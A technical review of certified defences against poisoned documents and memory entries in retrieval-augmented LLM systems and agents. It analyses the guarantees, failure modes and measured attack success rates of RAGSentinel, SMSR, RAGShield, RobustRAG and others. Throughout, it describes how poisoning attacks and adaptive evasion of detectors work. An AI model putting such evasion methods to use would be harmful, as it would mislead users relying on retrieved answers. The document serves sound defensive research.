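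The accompanying proof also offers little protection. If each swap changes the character score by at most δ, then r swaps can lower it by at most rδ. Gowda emphasises that δ is much larger than ε, so synonyms affect this score. But a larger δ weakens the limit because it lets the score fall further. A swap can make an entry's spelling more ordinary as easily as less ordinary, and an attacker who knows about the check can choose swaps that make it more ordinary.

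### Six encoders

Gowda repeated the detection test with six encoders, using a threshold two spreads above the mean, a store of 1,000 entries and five poisoned entries per attack. With triggered calibration, MEMSAD caught every AgentPoison entry with all six. The other attacks gave more varied results:

| Encoder | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | InjecMEM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 80% | 40% | 0.816 |
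| MPNet-Base | 100% | 40% | 0.886 |
| Para-MiniLM | 100% | 0% | 0.645 |
| E5-Base | 100% | 100% | 0.946 |
| Contriever | 100% | 40% | 0.759 |
| BGE-Large | 100% | 80% | 0.928 |

With only five entries, each accounts for 20 percentage points, and even catching all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The AUROC figures still suggest that the differences for InjecMEM are real. Gowda attributes these differences to the attack's templates, which are closer to the queries under some encoders than under others.

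All six encoders satisfy Assumption 5, so the theorems apply equally to the encoder that caught every InjecMEM entry and the one that caught none. The assumption can't be used to predict this difference, so a defender has to measure it.

The false positive rate also depends on the encoder. It was zero for five encoders and between 8.6% and 13.8% for BGE-Large. When BGE-Large's threshold was raised to 2.5 spreads, the false positives disappeared, but InjecMEM detection fell from 80% to 60%.

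### When the memory system rewrites the entry

Some memory systems, such as Mem0, use a language model to reword each entry they store. In Gowda's test, Mem0's rewording reduced the share of queries that retrieved AgentPoison's entries from 100% to zero, probably because it removed the optimised wording. The share fell from 14% to zero for MINJA, but only from 7% to 5% for InjecMEM, whose entries don't depend on exact wording.

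Rewriting takes about three seconds per entry. The detector has to run after rewriting for the guarantee to cover the stored entry. If MEMSAD checks the submitted text and the system then stores a different version, the certificate applies to an embedding that the retriever never uses, and the stored version could be closer to the victim query than the submitted one was.

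## Guaranteed filtering by agreement among retrieved documents

A detector that runs after retrieval examines the documents as the language model will read them, even if a memory system reworded them earlier. It can also compare several documents on the same question. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to remove documents that disagree with the majority. The paper proves that every remaining document is clean if the clean documents outnumber the poisoned ones, resemble each other closely enough and differ enough from the poisoned ones.

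The theorem's "closely enough" condition is so strict that the theorem can't apply to at least two of the paper's three worked cases, but the filter still removes every poisoned document in all three.

### The shift that each document causes

RAGSentinel uses a separate encoder, called the surrogate, which has no connection to the language model that answers the query. By default this is BGE-M3, an openly available text encoder. The surrogate first reads the question alone, in a prompt that ends with "Answer:", and RAGSentinel records the hidden state h₀, which is the final layer's vector at the last token. The surrogate then reads the question together with document i, which gives h_i. The document's shift is the difference:

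δ_i = h_i − h₀.

Ten documents require 11 passes through the encoder. Quan and colleagues' premise is that the shift reflects the answer a document supports. Three steps prepare the shifts for comparison:

1. **Selecting responsive dimensions.** Most dimensions of the hidden state barely react to any document. For each dimension, RAGSentinel takes the largest absolute change that any document causes. It keeps the dimensions where this value is at least the median plus the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. If the largest changes in five dimensions are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9, the median is 2, the MAD is 1, and the last two dimensions remain.
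2. **Clipping long shifts.** RAGSentinel computes the length of each shift and sets a limit B, again the median plus the MAD. It shortens any longer shift to length B without changing its direction.
3. **Subtracting the mean.** All the documents concern the same topic, so their shifts have a common part. RAGSentinel subtracts the average shift from each one, which leaves the residuals z_i.

Suppose the retriever returns all four documents in the OpenAI example and the surrogate has two responsive dimensions. The clean shifts are (5, 0) for the Altman document, (4, 3) for ChatGPT and (4, −3) for Apple, each of length 5. The forged Cook document causes a shift of (−20, 0). The median length is 5 and the MAD is 0, so clipping shortens the Cook shift to (−5, 0). The mean is then (2, 0), and the residuals are (3, 0), (2, 3), (2, −3) and (−7, 0).

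### The geometric median

RAGSentinel next needs a centre for the majority. The mean is a poor choice because one extreme document can move it any distance. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the given points:

c = argmin_x Σ ‖x − z_i‖.

On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the example, the four clipped shifts form a kite, and their geometric median is where the diagonals cross, at (4, 0). Any other point has a larger total distance to the four corners, because its distances to at least one pair of opposite corners add up to more than the diagonal between them. Without clipping, the forged document would move the mean from (2, 0) to (−1.75, 0), but the geometric median would stay at (4, 0) because the diagonals would still cross there.

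Quan and colleagues take the idea from distributed machine learning, where a server combines updates from many computers, some of which may be malicious. When they replaced the geometric median with the mean, the share of queries answered as the attacker wanted rose from 4% to 8% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 13% on MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches, but stayed at 9% on HotpotQA.

### Two distances and a radius

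RAGSentinel scores each document by two cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity). The anchor distance is the distance from the document's residual to the geometric median. The local distance is the average distance from the document's residual to the m nearest other residuals, where m = ⌈k/2⌉ − 1, or 4 for ten documents. It is meant to catch a document that points roughly towards the centre but has few close neighbours.

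The combined distance is

d_i = (1 − λ)·d_i(anchor) + λ·d_i(local),

where λ gives more weight to whichever distance varies more across the documents. In the example, m = 1 and λ = 0.39:

| Document | Residual | Anchor distance | Local distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | (3, 0) | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| ChatGPT | (2, 3) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Apple | (2, −3) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
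| Cook (poisoned) | (−7, 0) | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.83 |

Let R be the smallest radius that covers half the documents, here 0.45. RAGSentinel enlarges it to

R_adp = (1 + 1/(1 + σ_d))·R,

where σ_d is the MAD of the combined distances divided by their median. The enlarged radius lies between R and 2R, and here it is 0.79. The Cook document is far outside. From the documents inside, RAGSentinel passes the ⌈k/2⌉ with the smallest distances to the language model, which here means the Altman document and one of the two tied at 0.45.

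Enlarging the radius affects only which documents are flagged, not which ones reach the model. Since R already covers at least half of the retrieved documents, the final context always consists of the ⌈k/2⌉ documents with the smallest distances.

### Why clean documents need a majority

Suppose ten retrieved documents form two equally tight groups of five, one clean and one poisoned. Swapping the labels does not change the input to a filter that uses only the similarities among documents, so any such filter that keeps the clean group in one case keeps the poisoned group in the other. With six poisoned documents, the geometric median moves towards the attacker's group. *RoPoLL* (2026), which applies the geometric median to panels of AI judges, notes that the median's error has no fixed bound once a majority is corrupted.

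The guarantee requires a clean majority among the retrieved documents. A store may hold millions of clean texts, but an attacker can prevent that majority by filling only five of the ten retrieved places. The standard PoisonedRAG attack adds five texts per question, so it can fill all five places, but Quan and colleagues' main tests use only one poisoned document in ten.

### The assumptions and the theorem

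Theorem 1 concerns k retrieved documents, of which k′ are poisoned. It has three assumptions about them and their residuals:

- **Honest majority:** k′ < k/2.
- **Clean consensus:** The centre μ_b of the clean residuals has length at least r₀ > 0. Each clean residual is within cosine distance Δ_μ of this centre and within Δ_pair of every other clean residual. The clean group's diameter, the largest ordinary distance between two clean residuals, is at most Δ_E.
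- **Separation:** Every poisoned residual has a cosine distance of at least γ from every clean one.

The theorem then uses these quantities:

- η_c = kΔ_E/(k − 2k′) limits how far the geometric median can be from the clean centre.
- U = √(2Δ_μ) + 2η_c/(r₀ − η_c) is an upper limit on clean documents' anchor distances.
- L = ½(√(2γ) − √(2U))² is a lower limit on poisoned documents' anchor distances, or zero if the bracket is negative.
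- D = (1 − λ)U + λΔ_pair is an upper limit on clean documents' combined distances.
- G = (1 − λ)(L − U) + λ((m − k′ + 1)γ/m − Δ_pair) is a lower limit on the gap in combined distance between the farthest clean document and the nearest poisoned one.

If r₀ > η_c, γ > Δ_pair and G > D/(1 + σ_d), the final context contains exactly ⌈k/2⌉ documents, all of them clean. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since those documents may not contain it.

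### How the proof works

The proof begins with the geometric median. Imagine that each document pulls the median towards itself with a force of 1, whatever its distance. At the median, the pulls cancel out. Let t be the median's distance from the clean centre. Every clean residual is within Δ_E of that centre, so if t > Δ_E, each clean document pulls back towards it with a force of at least (t − Δ_E)/(t + Δ_E). Each poisoned document can pull away with a force of at most 1. Balance therefore requires

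(k − k′)(t − Δ_E)/(t + Δ_E) ≤ k′,

and solving for t gives t ≤ kΔ_E/(k − 2k′) = η_c. With one poisoned document in ten, the median is at most 1.25 clean diameters from the clean centre. *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) contains a separate proof of the same bound.

The next steps turn this into cosine distances. If the clean centre is far enough from the origin, a small displacement hardly changes its direction, so clean documents have small anchor distances. Poisoned documents point away from the clean ones and so also from the median.

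For the local distances, a poisoned document has at most k′ − 1 other poisoned documents among its m nearest neighbours. At least m − k′ + 1 of those neighbours are therefore clean, and each clean neighbour is at least γ away from it.

At least half the documents are clean, so R can't exceed the distance to the farthest clean document. Therefore, if the distance to the nearest poisoned document is more than R_adp/R times the distance to the farthest clean one, every poisoned document lies outside the enlarged radius R_adp.

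The proof is valid, but this last requirement is stricter than necessary. The enlarged radius never changes the final context, so it would be enough for every poisoned document to be farther away than every clean one, which G > 0 guarantees.

### How far apart the groups must be

Subtracting the mean makes the residuals add up to zero. If μ_p is the centre of the poisoned residuals, then

(k − k′)μ_b + k′μ_p = 0,

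and the distance between the two centres is k/k′ times the length of μ_b. With one poisoned document in ten, the clean centre is only a tenth of this distance from the origin. The clean group must therefore be very compact for all its members to point in a similar direction.

The theorem requires the length of μ_b to exceed η_c. Multiplying both by k/k′ gives

‖μ_b − μ_p‖ > k²/(k′(k − 2k′)) · Δ_E.

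The factor is smallest, at 8, when a quarter of the documents are poisoned, so the two centres must always be more than eight clean diameters apart.

Part of this demand comes from the bound on the geometric median. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved a tighter one, which replaces k/(k − 2k′) with (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a), where a = k′/k. For ten documents, the required separations are:

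| Poisoned documents | Separation in clean diameters | With Minsker's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 3.4 |

In the OpenAI example, the clean diameter is 6 and the centres are 9.3 apart, a ratio of about 1.6. When one document in four is poisoned, the theorem requires a ratio above 8, so it doesn't cover this example, even though the filter separates the documents easily.

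Clipping limits each shift to length B, so the centres can be at most 2B apart. With one poisoned document in ten, all nine clean shifts must then lie within 0.16B of each other. For two shifts of length B, this means a cosine similarity of about 0.987 or more.

Ordinary embeddings fall far short of this. *GuardRAG* measured average distances of 0.65–0.68 between clean documents retrieved for the same query and 0.60–0.81 between clean and poisoned documents. These averages imply a ratio of at most about 1.2. RAGSentinel's shifts are different vectors and may separate the groups better, but the ratio would have to increase more than sixfold.

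The theorem's other conditions raise the requirement again. The paper's second worked case has two poisoned documents in ten, λ = 0.17 and R_adp/R = 1.81. With these settings, even in the ideal case where all clean residuals point in exactly the same direction and all poisoned ones in exactly the opposite direction, the theorem requires r₀ > 5.3η_c, which puts the centres 44 clean diameters apart.

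Three changes to the analysis would reduce this figure without altering the filter. Dropping the unnecessary radius term lowers it to 33. The proof also replaces ½x² with the larger x, where x is the distance between two unit vectors. At x = 0.2, this turns 0.02 into 0.2. Keeping ½x² lowers the figure to 23, and using Minsker's bound then lowers it to 14. The remaining 14 comes mostly from requiring every clean document, including irrelevant ones, to belong to one compact group.

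### The three worked cases

In each case, two of the ten documents are poisoned. Across the cases, the poisoned documents give false answers about the location of the brain's cardiac and vasomotor centres, the television network that broadcast an episode, and the age for withdrawing money from a US retirement account. The table shows whether the smallest distance for a poisoned document exceeds the largest distance for a clean document multiplied by R_adp/R, as the proof requires.

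| Case | Nearest poisoned | Farthest clean | R_adp/R | Required poisoned distance | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain centres | 3.92 | 2.64 | 1.65 | above 4.37 | no |
| Television network | 3.11 | 1.64 | 1.81 | above 2.97 | yes |
| Retirement account | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.60 | above 3.13 | no |

The theorem's conditions imply this inequality, so they can't hold where it fails. They may not hold in the television case either, because they would also require the extreme separation calculated above.

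In the retirement case, one poisoned document is closer to the consensus than two clean documents, which are lists of questions without answers. Quan and colleagues nevertheless write that the poisoned documents consistently receive the highest distances. The filter still removes the poisoned documents because it keeps only the five closest documents. The fifth-smallest distance is 0.69, well below the nearest poisoned document's 1.84.

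Some of the printed numbers can't come from the stated formula. A cosine distance is at most 2, and so is a weighted average of two cosine distances, but seven of the 30 printed distances exceed 2, and the largest is 3.96. If all the distances in a case were multiplied by the same factor, the comparisons above still hold, because both sides are scaled equally. The retirement case also lists a clean document as inside a radius of 1.105, although its distance is 1.123.

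### What a sufficient condition offers

The filter may still work when this sufficient condition isn't met, and the condition can become harder to meet even as the filter performs better. With one poisoned document, increasing k from 8 to 18 raises the required separation from 10.7 to 20.3 times the clean diameter. In Quan and colleagues' tests, the same change reduced the attacker's success rate from 5% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 8% to 2% on HotpotQA.

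The theorem is still useful because it replaces a claim about all possible texts with conditions on a few vectors. If those conditions hold, no choice of wording can get a poisoned document into the context. A defender can partly check the conditions before any attack by running queries on a trusted store and comparing the diameter of the clean shifts with B. Since the centres can be at most 2B apart and must be more than eight diameters apart, a diameter of B/4 or more means the theorem covers no attack on that query. This is an estimate, because a poisoned document would also change B and the selected dimensions.

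The separation γ is harder to check. During an attack, the defender can see that one group of residuals is far from the rest, but can't tell from the geometry whether that group is poisoned. The distant group might be clean documents on a side issue, with the poisoned document in the majority.

The theorem doesn't apply when no document is poisoned, because the clean residuals then sum to zero, so their centre has length zero and the clean-consensus assumption fails. The filter still discards half the documents in this case.

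### What the clean documents agree on

In the television case, the document with the smallest distance, and so the most trusted, is an educational video about teenage love that has nothing to do with the network that broadcast the episode. In the brain case, only one of the five documents in the final context mentions the correct answer, the medulla oblongata, in its printed excerpt. The others mostly describe how the body regulates blood pressure. The consensus in these cases may reflect subject or style as much as support for a particular answer.

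Clean documents can also be outdated or contradict each other. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) studies this problem by testing medical question answering with research abstracts from different years. If most retrieved abstracts predate a new finding, the one that reports it may be the outlier, and filtering by agreement would then remove the most accurate document.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares answers instead of hidden states. A language model answers the query from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The filter keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and settles ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. If the second model never finds a contradiction between two clean answers and always finds one between a clean answer and a poisoned one, this set contains exactly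 the clean documents whenever most of the retrieved documents are clean, whereas RAGSentinel would keep only half of the retrieved documents.

The theorem for an imperfect model applies only when at most one fifth of the documents are poisoned. The probability of a poison-free result approaches 1 as the number of documents grows, but the bound is weak for small sets. With 20 documents, four of them poisoned, and the theorem's free constant μ set to ¼, false contradictions must affect fewer than 1.6% of clean pairs. Even then, the proof's upper bound on the probability that the clean documents fail to form a large enough consistent set is exp(−0.625), or about 54%. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but a poisoned document phrased to avoid contradicting one clean answer may avoid contradicting several.

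Shen and colleagues have the language model reply "I don't know" to irrelevant documents and remove those documents before the comparison. This makes the remaining clean group more uniform but can also leave it without a majority. In the brain case, if the document that names the medulla were the only clean one left, the two poisoned documents would outnumber it.

### Document-level errors

Quan and colleagues also measured how often the filter misclassifies individual documents, with one poisoned document in ten. A document counts as flagged if its combined distance exceeds R_adp. The attacks are PoisonedRAG, prompt injection (instructions to the model hidden in a document) and Adversarial Decoding, which generates fluent poisoned text. Each cell gives the false positive rate and then the share of poisoned documents missed:

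| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 6% / 5% | 3% / 10% | 6% / 6% |
| Prompt injection | 4% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 3% / 5% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 3% / 5% | 1% / 10% | 2% / 5% |

The filter withholds far more clean documents from the language model than its false positive rates of 1–6% suggest. The final context holds five documents, so even when the filter correctly removes the poisoned one, it also leaves out four of the nine clean ones, or 44%. The effect on answers varies by model. On MS MARCO without an attack, Mistral-7B answered 82% of questions correctly with or without the filter, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% with it.

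Performance declines well before the poisoned documents reach half. These are averages over the three datasets for PoisonedRAG with ten retrieved documents:

| Poisoned documents | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |

The honest-majority assumption holds in every row. One reason for the decline is that poisoned documents can be each other's nearest neighbours. A single poisoned document has four clean nearest neighbours, but when there are four poisoned documents, each may have only one, so the proof's lower limit on the local distance falls from γ to γ/4. The attacker's influence on the mean contributes little to the decline. With four poisoned documents, the attacker still succeeded 33% of the time when the subtracted mean was computed from clean documents only, which a real defender couldn't do.

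### Keeping the encoder secret

Quan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the surrogate encoder or observe the filter's decisions. The theorem doesn't require this secrecy, since it applies to any residuals that meet its conditions, but secrecy makes the separation assumption more plausible. An attacker who could compute the shifts could search for a false text whose residual lies close to the clean ones, which would make γ small. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim changes the hidden state in a way that rewording can't undo, but they support this with experiments, not a proof.

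Adaptive attacks on RAGSentinel raised the attacker's success only slightly, which is some evidence of its robustness. For each query, the attacker generated 50 poisoned texts, simulated the filter and chose the text most likely to pass. The attacker did not know which surrogate encoder the filter used and simulated it with BGE-M3. BGE-M3 is also RAGSentinel's default, so if the tests used that default, the attacker was in effect simulating the right encoder. Choosing among 50 finished texts is still a much weaker attack than repeatedly revising one text in response to the encoder's output, and the paper leaves attackers with direct query access as an open problem.

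A defender who relies on secrecy also has to choose an encoder that the attacker won't guess. The filter worked about equally well with the four surrogates that Quan and colleagues tested, so the defender could switch among them. But all four are publicly available, so an attacker could test a text against each one.

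## Guarantees from signatures and from voting

The secret in a signature scheme is a random key that nobody can find by trial, unlike RAGSentinel's hidden choice of encoder. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a document's wording or embedding. Voting doesn't need a similarity gap either, because a poisoned document can spoil only the answer based on it, and a few spoiled answers can't outvote the rest.

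### Checking where an entry came from

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) applies signatures to an agent's memory. A trusted server uses a secret key to compute a short tag for every new entry from its text, session and time (HMAC-SHA256). When a query arrives, the system checks the tags and drops every entry whose tag doesn't match. An attacker without the key would have to guess a 256-bit tag, which succeeds with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶.

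An attacker might use a badly configured database to insert an entry directly, without a valid tag. Sharma tested such insertions on 15 questions about a fictional company's policies. The insertions produced the attacker's answer 93–100% of the time without a defence and never with one. Checking tags needs no extra model calls, and accuracy without an attack stayed at 90%.

The tag doesn't cover the embedding stored beside the text, so it can't guarantee that the system will retrieve an entry for the right queries. It also can't detect deleted entries, and an outdated policy still has a valid tag. Changing the key, which Sharma recommends every 30 to 90 days, invalidates all earlier memories.

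Sharma also argues that signatures are necessary, based on a theorem that no deterministic filter judging each entry by its content and the query can have a worst-case certificate. The theorem is false as stated, because a filter that rejects everything never accepts poison, and neither does one that accepts only exact copies of approved texts. The proof supports only the narrower conclusion that a fluent false entry can be as similar to the query as a true one and so pass a similarity threshold. The theorem also doesn't apply to Quan and colleagues' consensus filter, which compares documents with one another.

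### When an authorised writer stores the poison

A valid tag shows that an entry came through the approved route, not that it is true. If an employee types the false sentence about Tim Cook in an ordinary session, the agent stores it and the server signs it. When signatures were the only defence, such entries succeeded 93–100% of the time in Sharma's tests.

The agent can also write the poison itself. In another test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which recorded the conversation in its memory through the signed route. The poisoned entry was among the retrieved candidates in all 150 trials, and without a defence the agent gave the attacker's answer in 65.3% of them. The signature check can't stop this attack because the agent is an authorised writer.

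A watermark, a hidden mark that a trusted writer leaves in its text, can serve a similar purpose to a tag. Gowda uses one alongside MEMSAD and reports that composite defences caught every poisoned entry with no false alarms, but this result is empirical and MEMSAD's certificate doesn't cover it. Either kind of mark also separates clean entries from poisoned ones only if the poisoned ones lack it. MINJA plants its entries through the agent, so an agent that marked everything it wrote would mark those entries too.

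### Trust tiers and taint

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) extends the idea to documents from many publishers and is intended for government services. Each document carries an attestation, a record containing its source, a trust tier, a timestamp, a hash of its text and a digital signature. The system rejects documents with missing or forged signatures. The signature covers the hash, source and timestamp but not the tier, so the system should look up the tier from the source instead of trusting the value in the record.

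The trust tiers run from 1.0 for federal law to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. Retrieval ranks documents by similarity multiplied by trust. If the Cook document were a public comment and the Altman document an agency publication with a trust of 0.8, their scores would be 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64. The Altman document, which is the true one, would rank first despite its lower similarity.

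RAGShield also attaches a taint label to each piece of text, and combined text gets the worst label among its parts. An answer based on nine official documents and one public comment therefore gets the comment's label. Patil proves that no later step can improve a label. The system can therefore warn about or block answers that used weak sources. The labels don't flag a false document signed by an insider at a trusted agency, because it starts with a good label and keeps it.

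Patil's first theorem concerns a store in which only a fraction p of the documents have valid attestations. According to the theorem, an attacker who can't sign succeeds at most (1 − p) times as often as without the defence. This bound fails because attack success isn't proportional to the unsigned share of the store. The *PoisonedRAG* experiments showed that five texts per question can be enough even in a store of millions. If 99% of a store has attestations and those five texts are in the other 1%, the retriever still finds them as easily as before, but under the theorem the success rate would be below 1%. The theorem does hold when every document needs a valid signature, because an attacker who can't sign then never succeeds.

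Patil's experiments, on 500 passages and 200 queries with simulated signatures, show where this protection ends:

| Attacker | No defence | Attestation only |
|---|---|---|
| Adds unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Forges signatures | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The full system also compares each new document with the existing collection, and this reduced both insider rates to zero. These comparisons have no certificate. One of them flags a new document if its similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, a range that could include many genuine updates. Patil reports no false positives, but the comparisons don't check documents already in the established collection, so that figure may not include any genuine new documents.

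An insider can also edit a document already in the store. Patil changed single numbers in 20 existing passages, such as a year from 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full system. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals. Recording each document's hash at deployment would expose the edit, unless the insider can also replace the hash.

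### A vote among ten documents

Voting is useful against authorised writers because it doesn't depend on who wrote the poison. Suppose the retriever returns ten documents and the model answers "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" from each one separately. Seven answers are "Altman", two are "Cook" and one is "I don't know". The system returns "Altman", the answer with the most votes.

Now let an attacker replace k′ of the ten documents. At worst, each replaced document had voted for the winner and its replacement votes for the runner-up, so each replacement reduces the lead by two. The winner is therefore safe if

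lead > 2k′.

Here the lead is 7 − 2 = 5. "Altman" still wins 5 to 4 after two replacements, but could lose 4 to 5 after three.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RobustRAG, uses a less demanding rule for an attacker who adds documents. Adding k′ documents pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked ones, so the top k − k′ clean documents keep their votes. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if its lead among the remaining clean documents exceeds k′. Suppose the three lowest-ranked documents in the example are the two that support "Cook" and the one without an answer. The other seven all support "Altman", so the lead is 7 and three added documents cannot change the answer. If the attacker controls five of the ten places, only five clean votes remain and no lead can exceed five, so the rule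 cannot guarantee any answer.

For a plain vote, a defender can check the first condition on live documents without knowing which are poisoned. If at most k′ of the ten documents are poisoned, restoring the originals would change the lead by at most 2k′. So if the observed lead is above 2k′, the clean documents would have produced the same winner. The defender must assume a value for k′, and the winner may still be wrong if the clean documents contain errors.

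Xiang and colleagues instead use the certificate to evaluate the system in advance. Using test questions with clean documents and known answers, they measure certified accuracy, the share of questions for which no attack within the limit can make the answer wrong. Certified accuracy holds even if the attacker knows the documents, the model and the defence.

### Voting on free text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but free-text answers are harder because different strings, such as "Altman" and "Sam Altman runs the company", can have the same meaning. In Sharma's 15 trials, counting identical strings let the attack succeed 93.3% of the time, while counting verdicts on the same answers reduced this to 13.3%. The poisoned runs repeated one specific claim, whereas the clean runs expressed their uncertainty in many different ways, so the poisoned answer won the string count even though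 it came from a minority of the runs.

RobustRAG's first method counts keywords. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system drops "I don't know" answers and extracts keywords from the rest. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count. With n remaining answers, the system keeps keywords whose count reaches min(0.2n, 3). The model then answers the question using only these keywords.

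Suppose nine clean answers survive and one poisoned answer is added, so the threshold is min(0.2 × 10, 3) = 2. Among the clean answers, "Altman" appears seven times, "OpenAI" four times, "2019" once and "Cook" never. The attacker can't remove "Altman" or "OpenAI" from the list of kept words, and can't raise "Cook" above one. The attacker can only choose whether "2019" reaches two and enters the list. The certification procedure generates an answer from each of the two possible lists and certifies the question if both answers are correct. With j words that the attacker can add or leave out, there are 2ʲ lists, and the procedure does not attempt certification when j exceeds 15.

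The threshold works only when there are enough clean answers. If only four documents yield an answer, a poisoned fifth answer makes the threshold min(0.2 × 5, 3) = 1, so the attacker can put any word on the list and no certificate is possible. The published pseudocode includes only words from the clean answers, so it would miss this case unless the implementation checks for it separately.

The second solution, decoding aggregation, combines the documents one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each document, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the system adds these up across documents. A poisoned document can add at most 1 to any token's total, so for short answers the leading token is safe if its lead exceeds k′. For longer texts, the system accepts the leading token only if its lead exceeds a margin η, and otherwise uses the token that the model predicts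 without any documents. With η = 4 and one poisoned document, there are three cases:

- If the lead among the clean documents is above 5, the system always chooses the leading token.
- If it is above 3 and at most 5, the attacker can choose between that token and the model's own prediction.
- If it is 3 or less, the system always uses the model's own prediction.

The attacker can't insert a different token in any of these cases, but the text relies more on what the model already knows. For short biographies written by Mistral-7B, raising η from 1 to 4 increased the certified quality score from about 46 to 51 out of 100, but lowered the clean score from 71 to 63.

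These 2024 certificates were the first of their kind for free-text answers. On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about the news, keyword aggregation with Mistral-7B answered 71% of 100 questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38% against one poisoned document in ten. On a multiple-choice version, where the system could use a plain vote, accuracy without an attack was 81% and certified accuracy was 71%.

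Part of the gap between 71% and 38% is probably due to how few of the retrieved documents support the correct answer. Shen and colleagues later reused the same 100 questions and found that, on average, only 26% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. With two or three supporting documents out of ten, a correct answer can win the vote without a large enough lead to be certified.

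Answering from each document separately also fails when the answer depends on combining two of them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document can answer. They suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones, or grouping several documents together. Larger groups give the model more context but leave fewer votes. Ten documents in groups of three give four votes, and one poisoned document can control one of them.

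### A graph of contradictions

RobustRAG combines the separate answers, whereas ReliabilityRAG uses them to select documents, which the model then reads together. To select them, ReliabilityRAG builds a graph in which each document is a point, and a line joins two points if a second model finds that the answers from those documents contradict each other. It keeps the documents in the maximum independent set, the largest set of points with no lines between them.

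Shen and colleagues illustrate this with five documents. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are clean and support Altman, while 4 and 5 are poisoned and support Cook. The second model detects that document 4 contradicts all three clean documents, but detects only that document 5 contradicts document 3. The largest sets with no detected contradictions are then {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The tie-break by rank selects {1, 2, 3}, so the missed contradictions do no harm. If document 5 had ranked above document 3, the system would have chosen {1, 2, 5}, which includes a poisoned document.

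The theorem for imperfect contradiction detection, which requires k′ ≤ k/5, sets separate limits on two kinds of error. Let m = k − k′ be the number of clean documents, ε₁ the rate of false contradictions between clean answers, and ε₂ the rate of missed contradictions between clean and poisoned answers. For constants 0 < μ < ½ and 0 < δ < 1, the theorem requires

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

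where e ≈ 2.718. The probability that the chosen set contains poison then falls exponentially as k grows.

In the earlier example with 20 documents, false contradictions had to stay below 1.6%, but missed contradictions can reach about 25%. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues chose has an accuracy of about 91% on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Its errors may be rarer on short answers, but at the benchmark error rates neither condition would hold. As with RAGSentinel, the method can still work well when the conditions of its theorem aren't met. In simulations with ten documents, 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, poison rarely entered a largest set until about three documents were poisoned.

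The proof also assumes that a document has the same effect alone as it does alongside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a document that looks harmless alone and misleads the model only when the model reads it with others. RobustRAG doesn't need this assumption when it isolates every document, because the model never reads two retrieved documents together.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked ones, and build the graph from the 20 answers. In their worked example, poisoned documents have a total weight of 0.10, so a sample is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The chance that too few samples are clean is at most 2.1%, so they conclude that the answer is robust at least 97.9% of the time.

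With their default weights for 50 documents, the top-ranked document has a weight of about 0.10, so the calculation should cover one poisoned document in first place. But in their RealtimeQA test, that document remained in the selected set for 61.4% of the questions. One likely reason is that the calculation counts every clean sample as a vote, while the system discards samples that give no answer. The calculation also assumes that the selection step always succeeds when most samples are clean. The poisoned document remained for 12.3% of the questions when it ranked 25th and for 0.8% when it ranked last.

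### Answering from random subsets

SMSR's second component limits the influence of entries that pass the signature check. It retrieves 20 signed memories, draws five at random and generates an answer, and repeats this until there are five answers. If one of the 20 is poisoned, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 25%. By Sharma's theorem, the attacker needs at least three of the five runs, and the probability that three or more include the poison is

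10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ = 10.4%.

The measured success rate was 8.0% over 450 trials. In the test where the agent wrote the poison itself, the full defence reduced success from 65.3% to 5.3%. The bound rises quickly with the number of poisoned entries or in a smaller pool:

| Retrieved memories | Poisoned | Certified limit | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
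| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |

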